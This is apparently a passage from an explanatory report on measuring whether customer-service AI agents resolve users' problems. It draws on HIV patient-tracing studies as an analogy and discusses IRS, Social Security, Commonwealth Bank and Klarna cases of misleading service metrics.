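If the agent solved none of those 40 problems, the sample represents 39 × 5 = 195 solved cases, and true success is 49.5%. If it solved all of them, the sample represents 79 × 5 = 395, and true success is 69.5%. Before allowing for sampling error, the true rate is between these two figures. In the original example, 56 of the 100 had a solution, so 17 of the 40 (43%) would have had one. The simple estimate of 62.5% would then be 4.5 points too high.

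The width of this range is the share of conversations that ended in silence multiplied by the share of the sample that staff failed to reach, here 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 20 points. A larger sample does not narrow it. If an operator emails all 500 silent leavers and 100 reply, the range is 40 points wide. If the operator picks 100 at random and reaches 90, the range is only 5 points wide, even though there are fewer answers. Money is therefore usually better spent on reaching more of a small sample than on enlarging it.

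Records can help with the people who don't answer follow-up calls. Suppose records settle 25 of the 40 missing cases and show that the agent solved 10 of them. Known successes then rise to 49 and 15 cases remain unknown, so the range narrows to 54.5% to 62%.

### HIV patients who stopped coming to the clinic

The East African HIV clinics described earlier sent outreach workers to trace a sample of missing patients for the same reason. In a well-known early study in Mbarara, Uganda, 3,628 adults began treatment between January 2004 and September 2007, and 829 of them later stopped coming. A health educator looked for 128 of those who had stopped and learned whether 111 (87%) were alive or dead.

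In *Measuring Outcomes of Antiretroviral Treatment in Africa* (2008), the University of California, San Francisco reports on a study it ran with Ugandan colleagues. The death rate after one year was 1.7% according to the clinic's records and 7.5% after researchers traced patients who had stopped coming. After three years, the figures were 2.3% and 12.2%.

Geng, Bangsberg and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding Reasons for and Outcomes of Patients Lost to Follow-Up*, give the count behind this correction. Of the 111 patients, 32 had died. Each of the 111 represents about 7.5 missing patients, so the 32 deaths represent about 239. (The published rates also take account of when patients started treatment and when they died.)

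Many of the missing patients had not given up on treatment. The health educator interviewed 48 in person, and 40 of them had recently seen a health worker elsewhere. The most common reasons for leaving were lack of transport and distance. Only six said they felt the clinic was not helping.

The patients sought in the Mbarara study were not strictly a random sample. Each month the clinic listed its missing patients, and the health educator looked for as many as he had time to. Geng, Glidden and colleagues (2011), in *Retention in Care and Connection to Care among HIV-Infected Patients*, show that 55% of the patients he sought lived in the clinic's own district, compared with 43% of all missing patients, a gap that chance would rarely produce. This may have affected the results, because patients who lived farther away were more likely to be in treatment somewhere else.

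Protecting patients' privacy left some outcomes unknown in the same study. When the health educator could speak only to a relative or neighbour, he did not ask whether the patient was still in treatment, since the question could have revealed that the patient had HIV. This left the treatment status of 31 living patients unclear, so Geng and colleagues made two estimates, one assuming that none of them was in treatment and the other that all were. The clinic's records suggested that 68.9% of patients were still in treatment after two years. The corrected figure was 78.9% under the first assumption and 86.2% under the second.

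*Estimated mortality on HIV treatment* (Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues, 2018) later used proper random sampling on a much larger scale in Zambia. It covered 165,464 adults at 64 clinics, of whom 28,111 were more than 90 days late for an appointment. The researchers chose 32 clinics, with larger ones more likely to be selected, and drew a random sample of 2,892 missing patients from them. Health workers received the names in random order, in blocks of 25, so the patients a clinic looked for would be a random group even if it stopped early. They searched medical records, made phone calls and visited homes, trying at least three times to find each patient.

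They found out whether 2,163 of the 2,892 patients (75%) were alive. Including these results raised the estimated two-year death rate from 1.9% to 7.0% (95% interval 5.7% to 8.4%). The untraced quarter may have differed from the rest, but even if all of them were alive, 412 patients (14% of the sample) had died without the clinics' routine data showing it.

Eastern Province had the highest recorded death rate among all patients, but after the correction from tracing, Western Province had the highest. Follow-up samples could likewise reverse a log-based ranking of two agents.

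*Retention and viral suppression in a cohort of HIV patients* (Sikazwe, Eshun-Wilson and colleagues, 2019) used the same tracing to estimate the share of patients still in care after two years.

| State of all patients after two years | Clinic records | After tracing |
|---|---|---|
| In care at the original clinic | 67.7% | 76.5% |
| In care at another clinic | 4.6% | 14.7% |
| Alive but out of care | not known | 3.9% |
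| Died | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Missing | 26.5% | none |

(These death rates are lower than those of Holmes and colleagues, possibly because Sikazwe and colleagues used the Aalen–Johansen method and Holmes and colleagues used Kaplan–Meier.)

The records therefore missed most of the deaths, but they also greatly overstated how many people had left treatment. Of the 2,163 patients whom the health workers traced, 836 were still attending their original clinic. It would have been a large mistake to assume either that all the missing patients had done badly or that they were all fine.

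Patients could be in care without their treatment working. In Lusaka Province, health workers also took blood samples, which showed high levels of the virus in an estimated 71% of missing patients, compared with 18% of patients who were attending their original clinic. High levels were common even among patients who had moved to another clinic without telling the first one. Asking people only whether they were still in care would have missed this, just as asking customers whether they are satisfied can miss an unsolved problem.

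### Differences between patients and service users

No published study appears to have followed up with a sample of people who left an AI agent. Without such a study, researchers often cannot tell what users did next. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 cases in which an AI model had advised someone about buying something. In 49 of them (73%), the user sent no further message about the purchase, so the log had no record of what they decided.

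The HIV studies show that tracing can work even where few people have phones, but an operator of an AI agent would lack some of the advantages the clinics had. A relative or neighbour can report a death, and in Mbarara 63 of the 111 answers came from someone other than the patient, but a neighbour is unlikely to know whether a chat agent fixed someone's router. Clinics also had patients' names and villages, whereas many chat users are anonymous. Few customers would welcome a home visit about a late parcel, so an operator may well reach a smaller share of its sample than the 75% in Zambia or the 87% in Mbarara.

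An operator also has to find out whether the agent or someone else solved the customer's problem. An HIV programme can count a patient who is alive and well at another clinic as a good outcome, but the agent still failed if the customer had to phone staff or ask a friend to solve the problem. The customer may not remember which answer helped, especially after several attempts.

Contacting people can also change the outcome. HIV programmes trace missing patients partly to bring them back into treatment, and an employee who phones about a missing refund will probably want to issue it. The operator should therefore record the outcome as it was before the call, and only then offer help. Otherwise, the follow-up will make the agent look more successful than it was.

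Follow-up results from one service are a poor guide to what happened to people who left another. *Outcomes of Patients Lost to Follow-up in African Antiretroviral Therapy Programs* (Chammartin, Zürcher and colleagues, 2018) combined nine tracing studies covering 7,377 missing patients. The share known to have died ranged from 8.5% in a study of children in Malawi to 50% in a study from Zimbabwe.

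*Correcting Mortality for Loss to Follow-Up* uses 15 earlier studies to offer a chart for estimating mortality among lost patients when a programme cannot trace any of them. In those studies, the more patients a programme lost, the smaller the share of lost patients who had died. Holmes and colleagues warn that the chart's estimates are not always accurate for a single clinic. Similarly, if a redesign doubles the number of users who leave silently, the operator cannot assume that the share who got what they needed is the same as it measured last year.

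In Chammartin and colleagues' data, the odds of failing to find a patient also roughly doubled with each standard deviation of extra delay before tracing. The best time to call an AI agent's customers is probably soon after the promised result was due, while they still remember the conversation.

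## Public audits and company cases

Government inspectors can demand an agency's records, question its staff and recalculate its published figures. Outsiders can rarely do the same for a company's AI agent. Recent US audits have examined the Internal Revenue Service and the Social Security Administration in this way. Many of their findings concern human staff or simple bots with prewritten answers, but the audits also show how a large organisation counts users who leave.

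### Live chat with tax-collection staff

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lets people who owe tax or have not filed a return chat online with its collection staff. They go through an automated chatbot first and can ask for a person at the end. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) examines both services. (TIGTA, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, audits the IRS.)

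When a chat with a human employee ends, the employee must record one of three codes. "Resolved or deflected" means that the employee either answered the question or referred the person to another part of the IRS, so a solved problem and a referral can get the same code. "Disconnected" means that either side left or lost the connection. "Referred to ACS" means that the employee told the person to phone the collection line.

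TIGTA found that the IRS had no performance measures for these chats, although the IRS made the live service permanent in June 2025. The records were also unreliable. For 2023 and 2024, the IRS's reports contained 635,684 resolution codes but only 613,056 live chats, because staff had closed some chats without a code and given others several. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, though the software allows three. IRS technicians suspected that staff were leaving finished chats open, since the software closes them only after four hours.

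| How the live chat ended | Number | Share of all | Share of those that reached staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved or deflected | 290,181 | 46% | 58% |
| Disconnected | 127,288 | 20% | 26% |
| Told to phone the collection line | 81,377 | 13% | 16% |
| Person left before reaching staff | 136,838 | 22% | |

TIGTA counts the last three groups, 54% of the total, as unresolved. The IRS excludes people who never reached staff from its analysis, which raises the resolved share from 46% to 58%.

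Neither figure is a success rate. Some "resolved" chats were only referrals. But some people whose chats were "disconnected" may have got their answer and closed the window, so TIGTA goes too far in calling its total the true number of unresolved chats. If all these people had been helped, and every "resolved" code were right, staff would have solved 84% of the problems that reached them.

The mismatch between codes and chats may also be larger than the apparent surplus of 22,628 codes. The total of 635,684 codes includes 136,838 chats in which the person left before an employee joined, so staff recorded only 498,846. If the IRS's count of 613,056 chats also leaves out these people, staff recorded about 114,000 fewer codes than there were chats.

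The number of people who left before reaching staff tripled, from 33,781 in 2023 to 103,057 in 2024. The 2023 figure excludes January, but that explains little of the rise. An analysis that excludes these people would miss the fastest-growing group. IRS managers suggested that chats go unresolved because waits are long or staff cannot discuss an account with someone who hasn't proved their identity. They could not check either explanation because the system doesn't record why a chat went unresolved.

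The IRS has not offered a survey after these live chats since September 2022. In April 2025, officials told the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) that a new one was coming, but by December they had still not submitted it for the clearance that federal surveys need.

### The tax agency's chatbots and voicebots

The collection chatbot gives preprogrammed answers and does not use generative AI. In March 2025, TIGTA tested 206 paths through its menus and found 29 responses (14%) that needed improvement, including some with broken links. TIGTA also typed 53 terms into the search box. For 44 of them (83%), the chatbot either failed to recognise the term or gave an insufficient response, which in some cases was computer code. These tests don't show how many people the chatbot failed, because users may type some of those terms often and others hardly ever.

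When a session ends without a transfer to a person, the chatbot asks whether its information was helpful. It then tells the user that the IRS is collecting the feedback to improve its service. IRS officials told TIGTA that they neither collect nor review the answers.

In an internal document, the IRS credited chatbots with reducing demand on its phone lines. TIGTA concluded that the IRS could not support this claim because it had never analysed the chat services' performance. The IRS agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations, but it promised only to evaluate the options for performance measures and the live chat survey.

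The National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads an independent office inside the IRS, has criticised the agency's other bots on similar grounds. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, 80% of survey responses about IRS chatbots between January and August 2025 were negative. People who answer surveys can differ greatly from those who don't, so this figure may not represent all users. The IRS told the Advocate's office that the division responsible for collection uses no chatbot survey, which appears to conflict with the survey questions TIGTA saw.

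Voicebots, which answer the phone and respond to speech, are harder to judge. In the 2025 fiscal year, 69.7 million callers used one on the IRS's main and compliance lines, and 34.3 million of them (49%) went on to a person. The IRS also reports a containment rate of 2.98% for voicebots run by its collection division. The Taxpayer Advocate Service defines this rate as the share of calls limited to or resolved within the voicebot. If the two figures cover the same calls, nearly half of callers neither reached a person nor counted as contained. Many of them presumably hung up, but they may also have called different lines.

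The Taxpayer Advocate recommended that the IRS adopt a measure for chatbots and voicebots that includes whether the bot resolved the taxpayer's issue. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's page of responses, the IRS replied that it already surveys users after both kinds of interaction on whether they were satisfied, whether the bot was easy to use and whether it helped with their issue. The Advocate's office answered that a satisfaction survey does not show why an interaction failed, and classed the recommendation as partially adopted and closed.

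The IRS has a point, since its third question is close to what the Advocate wanted. But the answers come only from people who stay to the end and choose to respond. To reach some of the others, the Advocate's office suggested letting phone callers agree to a survey at the start and leave contact details, so that the IRS can still ask them if the call cuts out. Those details would make a follow-up sample possible, at least among callers who agree. The IRS has not adopted the underlying recommendation to track why calls disconnect, replying that it cannot reliably tell whether the caller, the employee or a technical fault ended a call.

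The IRS also planned to introduce a "Customer Response Rate" by October 2026. The rate is the number of answered calls, answered live chats and closed paper cases, divided by everything received. The IRS describes it as the percentage of taxpayer inquiries "resolved", but a call would count once an employee answered it, even if the taxpayer's issue remained unresolved. The Advocate's office responded that the measure must also capture whether the issue was resolved.

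### Legal duties to measure service

According to TIGTA, the Taxpayer First Act of 2019 requires the IRS to develop metrics and benchmarks for its chat services. Section 280 of the budget office's Circular A-11 also requires federal agencies to survey the users of designated services and act on what they learn. The collection chatbot and live chat are designated services, and TIGTA found that the IRS was not complying.

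These rules bind public bodies, so they do not require a bank or a shop to measure resolution or offer a human. As TIGTA describes them, they also let agencies largely choose their own measures. An agency could collect metrics and survey answers without finding out what happened to people who left.

### Accurate figures for part of the service

A published figure can be correct and still describe only part of a service. For the 2024 tax filing season, the IRS reported that 88% of callers who wanted an employee reached one, after an average wait of three minutes. TIGTA (2025) found that both figures covered only 33 phone lines. The IRS has about 100, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service put the average wait across all of them at about eight minutes. 17% of callers got through on the line for people whose refunds the IRS has frozen over suspected identity theft.

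Callers who reach an employee may not get help either. TIGTA's inspectors listened to 200 recorded calls to two IRS lines from three months of 2025. About a quarter of the callers did not receive quality service, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*, though the IRS would count all of these calls as answered.

### Social Security's wait times

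The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits to about 75 million Americans, has published figures about its national phone line that are accurate but easy to misread. In 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren doubted the agency's claims about the line, and she and its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, agreed to an independent review. For *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), the SSA Office of the Inspector General recalculated the monthly figures from the phone system's data and found the published ones accurate.

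The agency's main measure is the "average speed of answer", which it defines as the time callers actively wait on hold before speaking to an employee. If the expected wait is over five minutes, the system offers to call back. The agency counts anyone who accepts the first offer as having waited zero minutes, however long the callback takes.

In the 2025 fiscal year, which ended that September, employees spoke to 9.3 million callers who had stayed on hold and 23.8 million who had chosen a callback. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* puts the average wait on hold at 59 minutes. The audit puts the average wait for a callback at 109 minutes. With callbacks at zero, the average is roughly

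(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) / 33.1 = 17 minutes

which is close to the 15 or 16 minutes reported for the year. With the actual callback times, it is

(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 109) / 33.1 = 95 minutes

Both calculations are right, but the first estimates how long people spent on hold, and the second how long they took to reach an employee. Callbacks let people do something else while they wait, so there is a case for reporting time on hold separately. But if every caller accepted a callback, the average speed of answer would be zero even if they all waited two hours.

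Both averages exclude people who never reached an employee. The phone system recorded 21.3 million calls as "abandoned in queue". In September 2025, when the average speed of answer was 7 minutes, callers who gave up had typically waited 22 minutes. The abandoned calls also include callbacks that staff had not made by the end of the day, which the agency cancels even though the caller may still be waiting.

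### Calls that end in automation

Social Security reported that it "served" 68 million callers in the 2025 fiscal year, 65% more than the year before. This total includes every call its automated system handled.

| Outcome of calls to the national line | Calls | Share | Counted as served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated system handled the call | 35 million | 37% | Yes |
| Employee handled the call | 33 million | 35% | Yes |
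| Caller abandoned the call | 23 million | 25% | No |
| Busy signal | 3 million | 3% | No |

More than half of the "served" calls therefore ended without the caller reaching an employee. Some of these callers wanted a simple service that the system can provide, such as a replacement Medicare card. Others spoke to a bot that answers 74 common questions. The SSA Office of the Inspector General says a call counts as abandoned in the automated system if the caller hung up before giving a response or completing a task. A caller who asked a question, got a useless answer and hung up would therefore seem to count as served.

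AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* reproduces an exchange in which a caller asked the bot twice how to estimate a benefit. The bot referred the caller to the agency's website both times, then added that anyone who was finished should feel free to hang up. A caller who now knew where to look would have hung up, and so would one who had no internet access. AARP, which represents older Americans, made about 25 such calls and found that the bot struggled with some basic questions, though AARP acknowledged that the test was not scientific. A legal-aid lawyer told AARP that the bot cut off some clients once it treated their questions as answered, but that it had improved dramatically since its launch.

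The agency offers a survey after calls with employees, and 87% of respondents said their issue was resolved on first contact. It has no such survey for people who dealt only with automation, and 37% of calls ended that way. If the 87% holds for everyone who reached an employee, which is generous, and nobody who abandoned a call or got a busy signal received help, the share of calls that resolved the caller's issue could be anywhere from 31%, if automation resolved none of the calls it handled, to 68%, if it resolved all of them.

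Automation also accounts for the whole increase in callers served. It handled about 300,000 calls a month in the 2024 fiscal year and 2.9 million a month in 2025. If 68 million is 65% more than the earlier total, that total was about 41 million, of which employees handled roughly 37 million. They handled 33 million in 2025. (This is approximate. The auditors did not check the 2024 data, and until April 2025 the agency counted each automated response as a separate call.)

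### The agency's case and its critics' case

The Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) presents the audit as a vindication, quoting the finding that the agency's figures were accurate and that overall phone service had improved. This fairly summarizes the auditors' conclusion. Over the fiscal year, the average wait on hold fell from 51 minutes to 19 and the average wait for a callback fell from 109 minutes to 62, so the improvement does not depend on counting callbacks as zero-minute waits. The auditors credited a new phone system and the reassignment of about 1,000 field-office employees to the phones. They did not examine how the reassignment affected field offices.

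But the same press release calls the average speed of answer, which fell from 30 minutes to 7, the "average wait time". Nextgov reports that Bisignano and the agency have used the two terms interchangeably. Warren accused Bisignano of lying about wait times and said the true waits were more than three times as long as he had claimed. The audit supports her on the length of the waits, but it did not find that anyone had falsified a figure.

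Critics also object to the agency's decision in July 2025 to remove most of its phone measures from its website, including the wait for a callback. Bisignano told lawmakers that wait-time figures were "discouraging" and might put people off calling, according to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*. Kathleen Romig, a former agency official, told KFF that the remaining statistics gave a "very distorted view". Former officials also said the agency had tested a similar bot under the previous administration and held it back because it was not ready.

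The published figures have kept improving. The Social Security Administration (2026) gives an average speed of answer of 0.6 minutes for July 2026, and *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives 5.6 minutes for the full fiscal year. If callbacks still count as zero minutes, part of the improvement could come from more callers choosing them. The figures the agency sent to Congress are more persuasive evidence that more callers are getting through, because the answer rate rose from 48% in the first seven months of fiscal year 2025 to 75% in the same months of 2026. The agency also reports that call routing and automation now handle 40% of calls, but that figure doesn't show how many of those callers got what they needed.

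Critics attribute the gains partly to temporary staff transfers and greater reliance on online services, according to ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026). Bisignano dismisses the criticism. He is now also chief executive of the IRS, so he oversees both agencies' measures.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Company cases usually become public because something went wrong and someone influential objected. They can show that a measure failed once, but not how often such measures fail, because companies whose figures were right or whose mistakes went unnoticed rarely become public cases.

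In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service roles after introducing a voice bot to sort incoming calls. The bank had estimated that the bot would reduce calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) reports that a spokesman argued that technology such as AI made it easier and faster for customers to get help.

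The staff's union, the Finance Sector Union, disputed this. In *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, it reports that calls were rising, the bank was offering overtime and team leaders were having to answer phones. It also complains that the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

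In August, the bank reversed its decision and conceded that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", as quoted by Crozier (2025) in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. It also conceded that workloads had increased, according to an Australian Financial Review report summarised in *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). The 45 employees received an apology and could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment.

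A rise in calls is weak evidence that the bot failed, though news reports often treat it as proof. Suppose staff had been taking 50,000 calls a week, and the bot then dealt with 2,000 of them while an unrelated problem produced 3,000 extra. Staff would take 51,000 calls, so the bank would be right that the bot reduced their workload but wrong that it needed fewer of them. The total could also reach 51,000 if the bot sent callers away without an answer and many of them phoned again. To tell these cases apart, the bank would have to follow individual callers, or randomly assign some callers to the bot and compare them with the rest.

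The bank reversed its decision on jobs but has not abandoned AI. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reports plans to extend an agent that connects customers to support. The wider dispute about jobs continued in November 2026, when the heads of Australia's four biggest banks faced a two-day parliamentary inquiry over thousands of job cuts linked to AI and offshoring, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

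### Klarna's support assistant

In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna reported that customers were about as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers now resolved their issues in under 2 minutes instead of 11.

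The announcement did not define a repeat inquiry, so the 25% fall is hard to interpret. It also did not explain how Klarna decided that an errand was resolved. If Klarna counted customers who gave up after a minute as resolved, including them would have made the average resolution time look better.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when organising its customer service, and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting remote customer service staff so that customers could always speak to a human. It kept its AI assistant, and later that year raised its estimate of the assistant's workload to the equivalent of 853 full-time staff.

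The 2024 figures could still be accurate despite Siemiatkowski's admission, because an assistant can match human staff on average satisfaction and still serve people with complicated problems badly. The estimate of 853 staff measures only how much work the assistant took over, not how well it served customers.
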